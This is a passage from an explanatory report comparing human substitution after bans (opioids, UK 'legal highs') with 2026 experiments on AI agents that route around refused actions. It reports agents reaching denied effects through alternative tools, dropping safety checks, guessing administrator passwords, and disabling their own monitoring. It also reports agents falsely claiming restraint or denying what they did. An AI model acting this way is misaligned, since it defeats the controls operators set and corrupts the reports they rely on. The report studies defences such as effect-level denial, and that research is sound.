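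Researchers disagree about how much of the heroin epidemic to blame on the pill. Powell and Pacula say their earlier work with Abby Alpert suggests that the pill explains the vast majority of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, and possibly all of it. A working paper described in Bangor Daily News' *How an abuse deterrent drug created the heroin epidemic* (2017) attributed "as much as 80 percent" of the shift to heroin to the pill. Cicero and Ellis think the pill cannot be the only cause, because heroin use among the people they surveyed kept rising after OxyContin misuse had levelled off. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (2022) calls the findings mixed and cites studies in which the move to heroin began before 2010. An earlier start is compatible with the sharp acceleration that Evans and colleagues dated to September 2010, but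 it makes it harder to say how many of the later deaths would have happened anyway.

### A ban defined by effect

For years Britain had banned recreational drugs by naming particular substances, and manufacturers responded with slightly different molecules that shops could sell as "legal highs". The chemists' search for legal variants closely resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy. The Psychoactive Substances Act, which came into force on 26 May 2016, was meant to end this cycle of bans and new variants. It banned the production and supply, for human consumption, of any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect, apart from exempted ones, so changing a drug's molecule no longer took it outside the law.

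The open trade collapsed. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reports that 332 shops stopped selling the drugs and 31 closed. Of 104 British websites that had sold them, 3 were still active in Britain in August 2017, though 17 had said they were moving to the EU. In England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had used one of the drugs in the past year fell from 0.7 to 0.4 percent (from about 244,000 people to 143,000). Among those aged 16 to 24, it fell from 2.6 to 1.2 percent.

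Much of the remaining trade moved to different sellers. Street dealers, many of whom already sold heroin and crack, took over sales of synthetic cannabinoids, in some places almost at once. Prices rose, and some young people told researchers that the drugs had become harder to get.

New molecules also kept appearing. Government forensic tests identified 8 in the year to March 2017, the same number as the year before. The Home Office suggests that chemists still had reasons to invent them, because the older Misuse of Drugs Act carries heavier penalties and other countries have their own bans to get around. Narrow rules that sit alongside a broad one, or apply in other countries, can therefore still encourage substitution. The variety on sale did shrink. A Welsh testing service found 128 of these substances in the year before the newer Act and 73 in the year after, although part of that fall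 may be because some synthetic cannabinoids were reclassified under the older law.

Whether users moved to other drugs is much less clear. The Home Office found no significant rise in the use of any other drug in the year when use of the banned substances fell. But the fall came from people who also used other illegal drugs, and they could have taken more of those without changing the number of people using them. Frequent use of other drugs went down that year, which counts against a large shift. Drug workers, however, described clients going back to cannabis or heroin. The Act also applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison area.

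The results were worst in prisons. Among Scottish prisoners surveyed in 2017, 18 percent had used the substances in prison, up from 11 percent in 2015, even though fewer had used them before arriving. Results for homeless people varied from place to place. In a small survey in Exeter, the share of users who took the drugs regularly fell from 61 to 25 percent in seven months, but drug workers in Sheffield saw no effect.

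Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, shows that a broad definition isn't enough to reduce drug use either. Defendants argued that the Act didn't cover the gas, but the courts ruled that it did. In 2017/18, about 2.3 percent of adults under 60 had used the gas in the past year, the same share as four years earlier.

The Home Office concluded in its review that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, which campaigns for drug reform, responded in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) that the same review was an admission of "extensive failure", because the trade had gone to street dealers and use had not fallen among children or homeless people. The fall in the number of users supports the Home Office, but Transform has a point about the people most at risk. In *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, Humphries (2022) reviewed what had happened since and also saw a gap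 between politically convenient legislation and reducing harm.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

Training slides from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing classify 94 percent of offenders as opportunistic and 6 percent as chronic or career offenders. Opportunists often give up when a crime gets harder. When researchers interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43 percent said they would look for another target after being blocked. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and went home for the day.

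People who try a forbidden request on a chatbot out of curiosity may behave much like opportunistic offenders, so the crime reviews give some reason to expect that a refusal will stop many of them. By contrast, a government that wants computing power for its national AI programme can pay people to look for alternatives for years, and an organised criminal group can do the same on a smaller scale. Software that optimises for a result will also keep searching unless it has been trained to stop. For all three, the average from the crime reviews probably underestimates substitution.

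The OxyContin case is a closer match for actors who badly want the effect, but its result doesn't transfer directly either. Heroin was a ready substitute with an established network of sellers, whereas a buyer cut off from the best AI chips may find nothing comparable for some time. The differences between American states suggest that anyone planning a restriction should first find out how easily the restricted party can get the next-best substitute. They should also keep measuring after the first results, since the growth in total overdose deaths became clear only when researchers extended their data to 2017.

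The British Act offers some support for defining a ban by its effect, because it removed the legal advantage of inventing a near-copy. Its weakness was enforcement, since police cannot watch every sale. A program that checks every action an agent requests doesn't have that problem, but it has to identify the effect in each case, and in Britain that sometimes required a court ruling.

An evaluation of an AI safeguard also needs a buffer. For a patched jailbreak, it might be other phrasings of the same request, and for a closed account, it might be rival services and open-weight models. Testers who check only the nearest phrasings are using a very small buffer, and could find no displacement even if determined users have moved to another model.

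## Experiments on agents that are refused an action

In the main part of their study, Lian and colleagues tested nine models on 43 invented office tasks in 23,056 runs. The file-transfer test was a small follow-up in real software.

In each task, a user asked for something and the agent called the obvious tool. The call failed, but one other tool could produce exactly the same effect. The tasks involved files, email, payments, cloud systems, code, and customer and staff records. In one, the user wanted the agent to turn off someone's multi-factor login. In another, the agent was supposed to pay $48,500 without the second approval that company policy required.

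The researchers varied why the call failed and what the agent saw next. The failure message gave a policy denial, a technical fault or no reason. In some runs the alternative tool was missing, and in others it was present but nothing drew attention to it. In the rest, the agent also received a *recovery hint*, a sentence of troubleshooting advice that named the alternative. A script checked the agent's calls for whether it had achieved the failed call's intended effect. Achieving it counted as a breach after a denial and as a successful recovery after a fault.

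Every denial stated that the host's policy had refused the call. To make the runs comparable, the researchers scripted the conversation up to the failure, then let the agent act for up to six steps.

### How often agents switched

The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model achieved the effect with the alternative tool, across the 35 tasks that an employee might innocently request. Any hint was in the failure message itself.

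| Model | Denial, no hint | Fault, no hint | Denial with hint | Fault with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29 | 38 | 100 | 99 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 30 | 67 | 88 | 95 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 22 | 50 | 86 | 99 |
| gpt-5-nano | 15 | 65 | 77 | 97 |
| gpt-6-luna | 19 | 53 | 75 | 94 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 3 | 17 | 72 | 95 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 4 | 21 | 46 | 84 |
| kimi-k3 | 18 | 55 | 17 | 62 |
| deepseek-flash | 6 | 27 | 3 | 43 |

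Without a hint, agents achieved the refused effect in 3 to 30 percent of runs, and all nine models switched routes less often after a denial than after a fault. When the message gave no reason, they behaved much as they did after a fault. So these agents look for another route by default, but a stated policy deters many of them. A restriction that produces only an unexplained error, as some operating-system limits do, lacks this deterrent effect.

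Because the alternative tool delivers the whole effect, *q* is 1 and the figures in the denial columns are estimates of *s*. The nine models average 16 percent without a hint, so a plain denial prevented about 84 of every 100 breaches. That is a good result given that a perfect substitute was available and took no extra effort to use, but obedience explains only part of it. The agents switched in only 44 percent of runs on average after a fault, even though switching was then the right thing to do. A simple breakdown would therefore have stopped 56 of the 100 breaches, and the words of the denial account for the other 28 of the 84 prevented. Those words had little effect on gpt-4o-mini, which switched in 29 percent of runs after a denial and 38 percent after a fault.

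When given a hint, seven of the nine models reached the refused effect in 46 to 100 percent of runs, each up 42 to 71 percentage points. The average across all nine rose to 63 percent, so the same rule now prevented only 37 breaches in every 100. gpt-4o-mini no longer treated a denial differently from a fault.

The hint may have worked by drawing attention to a tool the agent had overlooked, or by suggesting that the task was still worth pursuing. In the file-transfer test, gpt-4o-mini used a different tool from the one the advice named, which favours the second explanation. The main study has some evidence for the first, because more insistent wording changed the rate by at most five points in the four models tested, and gpt-6-luna reached 76 percent with a bare mention of the other tool, close to its 83 percent with the standard hint in the same position. Because each task had only one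 alternative, the main study can't fully separate the two explanations.

Hints of this kind are common. Lian and colleagues collected 403 different denial messages from public policy files for Gemini CLI, and at least 62 pointed the agent to another way to continue. Most of this advice was harmless, such as editing a template instead of a file containing secrets. The researchers also examined the 99 most downloaded servers that supply tools to agents through MCP, a widely used connection standard. At least 26 return failure messages with recovery hints, and in 3 of them a refusal or access error suggests another route.

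*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a research prototype in which a supervising program steers agents after errors. Its guide for permission errors contains similar advice: the agent can either use another source or honestly report that the information is unavailable. Using another source is fine if the agent is allowed to have the information and only lacks access to one database, but it causes a breach if the rule exists to keep the information from the agent.

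### High stakes did not protect a denial

Lian and colleagues rated 24 of the 43 denied actions as high-risk because they would, for example, expose sensitive data, disable a security control or destroy audit records. When the denial included the hint, the nine models together reached 62 percent of the high-risk effects, 60 percent of the medium-risk ones and 48 percent of the low-risk ones. The low-risk figure is less reliable because it comes from only three tasks. The other two figures are based on many more runs and show no sign that agents are more careful when the risk is higher.

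Eight of the requests were improper in themselves, such as a user asking the agent to delete the user's own access log. The agents therefore had a second reason to stop, but the six OpenAI models still went ahead in 40 to 80 percent of runs.

Two of the nine models resisted the hints. After a denial with a hint, Moonshot's kimi-k3 switched to another route in 17 percent of runs and DeepSeek's deepseek-flash in 3 percent. But they also recovered from faults less often, in 62 and 43 percent of runs, compared with 84 to 99 percent for the other seven. No model combined a low breach rate with a high recovery rate. A company that chose the agent that completed the most tasks when tools failed would tend to choose one that also gets around denials.

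Newer models are not reliably better either. Moonshot's kimi-k3 did far better than its predecessor, kimi-k2.6. But gpt-6-luna, the newest of the six OpenAI models, achieved the effect it had been refused in 75 percent of runs with a hint, compared with 46 percent for the older gpt-5.6-luna.

### Freer conditions and real software

An agent that starts in the middle of a conversation someone else wrote may behave oddly, so the researchers let four of the models plan every step themselves. In the runs that reached a denial with a hint, gpt-4o-mini breached the denial 91 percent of the time, gpt-6-luna 77 percent, gpt-5.4-nano 55 percent and deepseek-flash 13 percent. The models rank in the same order as in the main study, although two of the rates are noticeably different.

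The file-transfer test used OpenAI's own toolkit for building agents, and the actions took effect on a real disk. gpt-6-luna's behaviour varied more there than that of the other two models. When the rule covered only the file-moving tool, the model copied the customer list straight into the vendor's folder in 6 of 20 runs, so it was never refused. In 4 runs it was refused, and it stopped each time. In the other 10 it read in a note that an outside vendor collected the folder's contents each night, and it declined before trying anything, having recognised the forbidden effect without being refused. In one run, however, it copied the file and then falsely told the user that it couldn't place it there.

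Under the rule that covered every tool able to write into the folder, no file reached it, but the agents kept trying. After a denial with a hint, gpt-4o-mini attempted a copy in all 10 runs. gpt-5.4-nano attempted one directly in 12 of its 20 runs and gpt-6-luna in 8. The rule worked because it covered every route, and omitting a single tool would have let the file through. According to one public policy file, an earlier list of blocked commands let through 94 of the 145 attempts written to test it.

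### Effect-level denial

Lian and colleagues propose *effect-level denial*, under which a refusal applies to the effect, whichever tool the agent tries next. If *D*ₜ is the set of effects the host has refused by step *t* of a session, no call after step *t* may produce any effect in *D*ₜ.

A rule scoped to the effect has this property, but a rule scoped to one tool, like the one that covered only moving the customer list, doesn't. The host can also keep a record of what it has refused and compare each new call with it. In *ClawSentry*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a security monitor that does this, because a system that checks each call separately can't tell when an agent is asking again for something it was already denied.

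Lian and colleagues compared this memory with other remedies in another 11,352 runs. These runs used four of the nine models, and every failure message included a hint. For each remedy, they measured how often agents reached the high-risk effects after a denial and how often agents recovered from faults on the 35 ordinary tasks.

| Remedy | High-risk effects reached | Recovery from faults |
|---|---|---|
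| None | 63% | 83% |
| Remove hints from all failure messages | 18% | 34% |
| Remove hints from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Instruct the agent not to seek another route | 39% | 71% |
| Same instruction, with permission to recover from faults | 46% | 80% |
| Label the denial and state its scope | 44% | 77% |
| Have a second model review later calls | 7% | 9% |
| Remember refused effects | 0% | 81% |
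| Remember refused effects and remove hints from denials | 0% | 82% |

Removing hints from denials takes little work because the host already distinguishes the denials it sends from the faults it passes on. The remaining 18 percent breach rate matches the rate for these models without any hint, and comes from agents that found the alternative tool themselves. Removing hints from every message prevented no more breaches and took away most of the agents' ability to recover.

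Instructions and labels worked well for some models and hardly at all for others. The label cut gpt-6-luna's high-risk rate from 72 to 26 percent but left gpt-4o-mini's at 96 percent. An explicit rule in gpt-4o-mini's standing instructions lowered its rate only to 85 percent.

The second model blocked nearly everything, including 88 percent of the calls it reviewed after faults, even though its instructions allowed switching after a fault. This reviewer was gpt-4o-mini, the model that was worst at telling a denial from a fault. A stronger reviewer might well do better, so this result isn't much evidence against automated review.

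The memory's result of zero follows from its design, since it refuses any call that would produce a refused effect. The experiment measured the memory's drawbacks, which were very small. In 516 runs with faults, memory combined with hint removal never refused a call. With hints left in, the memory refused a later call in 61 percent of denial runs, compared with 15 percent when the hints were removed.

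This difference would matter if the memory were less reliable. If it failed to recognise one attempt in five, and each persistent agent tried only once, about 12 percent of denial runs would end in a breach if the hints stayed, and 3 percent if the host removed them.

The memory would be less reliable in practice than in the experiment, because the researchers gave the host the same exact test for each effect that they used to score the runs. A designer who has such a test has already avoided the main difficulty in Yudkowsky's nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. The test is easy to write for some effects, such as a particular file arriving in a particular folder. It is much harder to write for an effect like "confidential information leaves the company", because an agent could summarise a document in an email without moving any file.

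### How far the main study generalises

The tools in the main study were simulated, so a call that would have produced the effect counted as producing it. All nine models were low-cost, and three of them, gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-6-luna and deepseek-flash, ran with reasoning switched off. More capable models that reason before acting may better understand what a denial is for, but they may also be better at finding ways around it. The study can't show which tendency is stronger.

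Each task also had exactly one alternative tool, already on the agent's list. Agents in larger systems may have dozens of routes but have to find them first. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this, using 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools that agents had to search. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 percent of the tasks when its tools worked normally. It solved around 30 percent when the researchers disabled tools until only one workable path was left, and 11.4 percent when they left only the longest path.

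Those agents had missing or faulty tools but were not refused any action, so the drop reflects their ability, not their willingness to obey. The drop suggests that some restrictions hold because the remaining routes are hard to find. Such protection should weaken as models improve, even if nobody changes the rule or adds a tool.

### Replacing a step with a less protected one

Some rules allow an action only if a condition is met, such as scanning a file before uploading it. An agent can break such a rule by taking the action without meeting the condition. *The Detour Is the Danger* measured how often agents do this when the protective tool fails. In 756 runs, seven models carried out twelve kinds of task that required a backup, a scan or an access check. Some runs had no faults, some had faults at random points, and in others the researchers made the protective tool fail.

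When the researchers aimed faults at the protective tool, agents dropped the protection after the failure in 41 of 249 completed runs (16.5 percent). With random faults, they did so in 9 of 247 (3.6 percent), partly because fewer of those agents met a fault. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still finished the task, so an operator who looked only at the results would have seen nothing wrong.

However, agents also skipped the protection in 33.5 percent of runs with no fault. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped the protection after a failure, but left it out from the start in 25 of 36 runs with a targeted fault. These cases aren't substitution, and neither are gpt-5.4-nano's direct copies of the customer list.

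In a further 1,296 runs, the researchers varied how many times the protective tool failed and what evidence the agent received. In 68 of those runs, agents carried on even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the tool failed once, but in 20 of 36 when it failed three times. Qwen Plus, an Alibaba model, showed no such increase.

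Checking the condition at the moment of the upload, edit or query worked. In another experiment with 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred without this check, and none occurred in the 576 runs with it. But blocking alone left many legitimate tasks unfinished. After the protective tool failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the system only blocked the action, and 21 of 33 when the system also guided it towards a compliant way to continue. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 tasks with blocking alone and 35 of 35 with guidance.

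These results seem to conflict with Lian and colleagues' advice to keep recovery hints out of denials, but their denials forbade the whole effect, so any route to it was a breach. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, the agent was allowed to upload the file once it had scanned it, and the guidance helped it meet that condition. Advice after a refusal can therefore be useful if it leads to something permitted and a check on the effect remains in place.

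A system must also check whether permissions have changed. In scripted tests, a version that relied on previously recorded permissions carried out all 112 operations for which permission was no longer valid, while a version that rechecked each time rejected all 112. A memory of refused effects must also be kept current, or it will keep blocking a user who has since obtained approval.

Lian and colleagues also cite *Recovery Gone Too Far* (2026), a study of *risky fallback*. Agents in the study encountered an ordinary fault, such as a service's request limit, and could call a substitute tool that was safe in some circumstances and harmful in others. One such tool replaces the shared copy of a program's code, which can erase a colleague's work. Agents crossed the boundary of their task in 23 to 97 percent of the risky scenarios. No message had told them where that boundary was, so the figures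 measure how often agents fail to notice a limit and aren't directly comparable with rates of switching after an explicit denial.

Agents may also respond to a failure by choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that failures made this considerably more common, although a few models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, chose such tools less than 10 percent of the time overall. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of each tool's power, which reduced these choices by up to 19.3 percentage points across 544 scenarios and eight models. On most models, though, the descriptions mainly delayed the choice until the ordinary tools had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool that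 would do the job prevented the choice more often. In the best case, the share of tasks that the agent completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent.

### The incidents of 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that about 700 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, most often to learn how the test scored them. This fits the idea that an agent strongly driven towards a result will look far beyond the obvious routes. The agent that started the unsanctioned communication among the agents had decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately.

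The OpenAI case is hard to compare with the experiments on denials, however. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to test what the models could do, and a highly persistent internal research model was responsible for much of the activity. The investigators studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, not how well the safeguards worked. Their findings therefore include no rate of switching after a refusal to compare with the 3 to 30 percent in Lian and colleagues' study.

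In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both were doing internal coding work, and OpenAI didn't class the incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Neither agent had been refused an action, so these cases aren't substitution, but they resemble the experiments with hints, in which agents also treated text written for another purpose as permission. One of the OpenAI agents then falsely denied what it had done, much as gpt-4o-mini reported success without mentioning the refusal.

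METR also keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. METR picked 18 cases from its own tests because they seemed interesting and took 21 from reports Anthropic publishes about its models, so a company that discloses more will appear more often. The catalogue shows that such behaviour occurs outside experiments designed to provoke it, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out the agents that met a limit and stopped.

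## Tests of broader restrictions on agents and what they cost

In most of the experiments on refused actions, the rule covered one tool and left another available. An administrator can instead restrict the machine the agent runs on, so that the limit applies whichever tool the agent calls. Davidovich and colleagues measured how such restrictions affect agents' work. They ran twelve coding agents, each a model and the program that operates it, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a standard test of work done through typed commands. Every agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

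Each policy kept the previous one's limits and added more. The first gave the agent administrator rights, an open internet connection and permission to write anywhere. The second removed the administrator rights. The third also restricted the agent to 205 listed internet domains and let it write only in its workspace and a few temporary folders. The operating system applied the limits to every program the agent started, and before each run the researchers tried several ways to get around them to check that they worked. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they learned of it only through ordinary errors, such as a refused connection.

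Under the strictest policy, all twelve agents' success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and their spending per task rose by between 16 and 167 percent. The table shows six of the agents.

| Model | Success, no limits | Success, no administrator rights | Success, strictest policy | Rise in spending, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
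| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |

With three attempts per task, small differences between agents mean little, so the average across all twelve is more informative. It fell from 73.7 percent to 61.4 percent when the agents lost administrator rights, and only to 59.4 percent when network and file limits were added. The order of the policies partly explains the smaller second drop. An agent without administrator rights already can't install software in system folders, so the file limits had less to block. When restrictions overlap in this way, their combined effect on performance is smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

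### Tasks that needed a different method

The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible, and these account for roughly five to seven points of each agent's loss. On the other 82 tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Most of that remaining loss fell on the 32 tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent, and the average cost rose to 2.6 times its former level. On the 50 tasks where the original solution still worked, success went from 73.8 to 71.8 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. An organisation can therefore predict much of the loss from a policy before running any agents, by testing which of its existing methods stop working under it.

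In the 32 tasks, the rule-maker wants substitution. One task asks for a database program that the user can run as a command. The usual method puts the program in a system folder, which the policy protects, so agents built it in their own workspace. The user gets the program and the system folder is unchanged, so *q* is zero.

The benchmark's checker looked for the program only in the usual place and marked all 36 attempts as failures. When Davidovich and colleagues corrected it to also accept a program in the workspace, 80.6 percent passed, compared with 97.2 percent without limits. Their main results use the original checkers and so slightly overstate the losses. An evaluator who recognises only the usual method will record a permitted alternative as a failure.

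Finding another method raised costs even when agents succeeded. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, both with and without the strictest policy. On one task, the success rate stayed at 84 percent under the policy, but the median cost nearly tripled. On the other, success fell from 90 to 29 percent and the cost also tripled. After reading all 200 restricted runs, the researchers attributed 97 percent of the cost increase to agents building replacements for what the policy had blocked, for instance by compiling a tool from source code.

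The agents rarely gave up. Across the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs they ended early rose only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution.

Even this policy left many substitutes available. The benchmark's solutions drew on 30 internet domains, and the permitted list included only 9 of them. Blocking the other 21 was enough by itself to make only one task impossible, because permitted sites had equivalent material for the rest. That is a good outcome for a policy meant to keep agents on vetted sites, but if the aim had been to keep a particular file off the machine, *q* would often have been close to 1.

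The network limit made only one task impossible, which was to count the words and word fragments in a dataset the agent couldn't download. In 13 runs, an agent submitted the exact expected number even though it couldn't do the count, perhaps because it remembered the number from its training data, and the checker accepted it.

### Repeated attempts

Under the strictest policy, a third of the runs with complete records (675 of 2,051) hit at least one limit. In the runs where each limit stopped an agent, the network limit did so an average of 10.5 times per run, the limit on administrator rights 1.4 times, and the limit on protected files exactly once.

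About 62 percent of the network refusals were repeat attempts to reach a site that the policy had already blocked in the same run. Some of these may have been automatic, since software installers often retry failed downloads and the records can't distinguish those retries from an agent's decision. The agents also had no reason to think that a rule was involved, so the figure doesn't show that they were determined to break one. There were no repeat attempts after errors that looked final, such as one reporting a read-only folder, so clearly labeling network blocks as permanent might save a good deal of wasted effort.

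Davidovich and colleagues measured how much work is lost to security limits, but they didn't test how much harm the limits prevent. No task had a forbidden effect that an agent might reach by another route, so the study has no breach rate to compare with the lost work.

### A written rule and an enforced gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) counted attempts to cross a boundary. The study compared a rules file (written instructions stored with a project's code for agents to read) with a gate that blocks forbidden requests. The gate was a simple filter with no AI model, placed between the agent and a simulated online service.

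There were three arms. In one the project had no file, in another it had the rules file, and in the third it had a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rule in it. The neutral file was there to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of giving the agent more to read. Four coding agents did ordinary programming tasks in all three arms. Three of them (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) also faced four kinds of boundary:

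- A service refused a request, and its documentation described an older route marked "do not use".
- The agent's credential didn't work, but a more powerful one lay in a nearby file, along with instructions for a destructive command.
- Text in the project told the agent to send its access token to another address.
- A file recommended an invented software package that the task didn't need.

The gate covered the first three. Agents tried to cross in 5 of the 90 runs behind it (5.6 percent), 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate stopped all 11 requests in those runs. All five were among OpenCode's 30 runs. The other two agents never tried in their 60 runs, though that is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent.

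Dhuri had planned to run the first two arms without the gate as well, but a script error left it on throughout. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rules file reduces successful crossings. Only the neutral-file arm ran without the gate. In that arm, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service rejected some of them. One result hints that the rules file has an effect. In all 5 runs without the file, OpenCode used the powerful credential it had found. With the file, it tried to do so in 1 of 5 runs, and the gate blocked the attempt.

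These rates are far below the 46 to 100 percent that Lian and colleagues recorded for seven of nine models, but those models had received a hint recommending an alternative tool. Nothing marked that tool as forbidden, whereas Dhuri's documentation labelled the older route as off limits. Dhuri also tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and only one of Dhuri's four boundaries began with a refusal. At that boundary, agents tried the other route in 1 of 30 runs behind the gate. Without a hint, Lian and colleagues' agents switched in 3 to 30 percent of runs, which is closer to Dhuri's results.

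The ranking of agents didn't carry over between the studies, however. A DeepSeek model was the most restrained of the nine when it received a hint, but all the gated attempts in Dhuri's study came from an agent running one. The DeepSeek versions may differ, and OpenCode's own program may also have contributed, but restraint in one test is still weak evidence of restraint in another.

The rules file enforced nothing, but it lowered Codex CLI's pass rate on the hidden tests from 99.0 percent to 67.7 percent. One line of the file required an identifier for any operation a program might repeat, such as a payment, so that it couldn't take effect twice. Codex CLI applied this to operations for which the task hadn't asked for an identifier, and the tests failed. The other three agents had the same line, but their pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. A gate with a fixed list sets the same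 limits for every agent, but it stops only the requests that someone thought to list.

### A permitted way to stop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a formal way to ask for help gives agents an alternative when they can't finish a task within a restriction. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 software repair tasks and adds one of twelve obstacles. Six obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent doesn't have permission to change, require outside help. Three prevent testing but still allow editing, two disappear if the agent tries again, and in the last, the reported bug is already gone. Eight models produced 19,371 runs.

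For each lasting obstacle, the researchers defined what an agent must have seen to know that it was stuck. For the locked folder, this was a refused edit and a check showing that the administrator owns the folder. In the runs that needed outside help, agents collected this evidence 98.6 percent of the time, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0 percent of the runs used all 80 steps allowed.

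Some agents also tried improper routes, either guessing administrator passwords, trying to read protected credentials, or disabling the tests that their repair was supposed to pass. Every such request that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop, which fits the theory of a blocked search.

The researchers then added a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions to use it for lasting problems. Budget exhaustion fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, and the average number of calls after the evidence was available fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs with an improper request after that point fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. The agents could already end a task honestly by marking their work as unverified, so the tool did more than give them an honest way to stop. Because the tool always came with the instructions, the experiment can't separate their effects.

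The benefit varied greatly between models. The rate at which Kimi K2.5 exhausted its budget fell by 73 percentage points, while the two GPT-5.6 models had never exhausted theirs. Gemini 3.5 Flash made improper requests in 18 percent of runs without the tool and in about 4 percent with it. Qwen3-Coder 30B requested help in only a fifth of the runs that needed it, and its behaviour hardly changed.

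For that model, Chen and colleagues built a monitor that watches for known error patterns and reminds the agent to review what it can still do. On 102 new tasks, the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help rose from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. The system removed the obstacle when it accepted a request, and the share of blocked tasks that the agent eventually repaired rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. Success on tasks without obstacles stayed at about 50 percent.

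The help tool had a small downside in the main experiment. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help with a fault that would have cleared by itself, and all ten tasks failed. Somebody also has to read the requests. GPT-5.6 Terra judged that 74.1 percent of them contained enough information to act on. Most of the others explained the obstacle well but left out part of what the agent had already done. Terra gave its own requests the highest marks. It didn't know which model had written them, but a second judge would make the result more convincing.

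The obstacles in ImpasseBench were faults that needed repair. When a policy blocks an agent, however, reviewers should often refuse its request for access. A help channel that always granted the requested access would become a new route around the restriction. The tests therefore support giving agents a way to stop and report, but they provide little evidence of how well human reviewers would decide which requests to grant.

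### Whether agents know when to stop

A way out is useful only if the agent recognises when to take it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should do what the user asks. The other version changes a single detail, such as adding conflicting records or removing a tool, so that the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

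The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 percent of the tasks when they should have acted, but only 59.1 percent when they should have held back. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at stopping. The models also didn't hold back more reliably when a task would change something than when it only involved getting information. This resembles Lian and colleagues' finding that denials weren't respected more reliably when the stakes were high.

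Some warning signs appeared only after an agent had begun work. In 74 percent of the failures involving these signs, the agent had seen the sign in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. ImpasseBench found 115 runs in which an agent claimed to have held back when it had not, and in nearly all of them it had already carried out the critical action. These runs made up only 2.6 percent of the tasks that called for restraint, but an operator who relied on the agent's report would have believed that the agent had held back.

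The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but operators can't yet rely on agents to recognise limits that aren't enforced.

### Coverage and lost usefulness

The case for broad, enforced limits depends partly on whether anyone can build them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found 870 passages that set security rules. Only about 4 to 16 percent matched a control already built into the product, depending on how exact the match had to be. A ban on one named command usually has such a control, but a ban on saving passwords in a project's code has none, because the built-in controls can check commands and locations but can't check content for secrets. Rules that prohibit an effect therefore often remain advice that no built-in control enforces.

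Yan didn't count a control as a match if it would also block many safe actions. A team willing to lose those actions could presumably enforce some of the unmatched rules. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious the breaches are. Suppose that in every 100 tasks, a narrow rule would let through 3 breaches, while a broad one would stop them all but prevent 14 tasks from succeeding, about the average loss under the strictest policy in *Permission Denied*. The broad rule is worth having only if a breach does more than 14/3 (nearly five) times as much harm as a completed task does good. That would easily be true of an accidental leak of a customer database, but not of an untidy folder.

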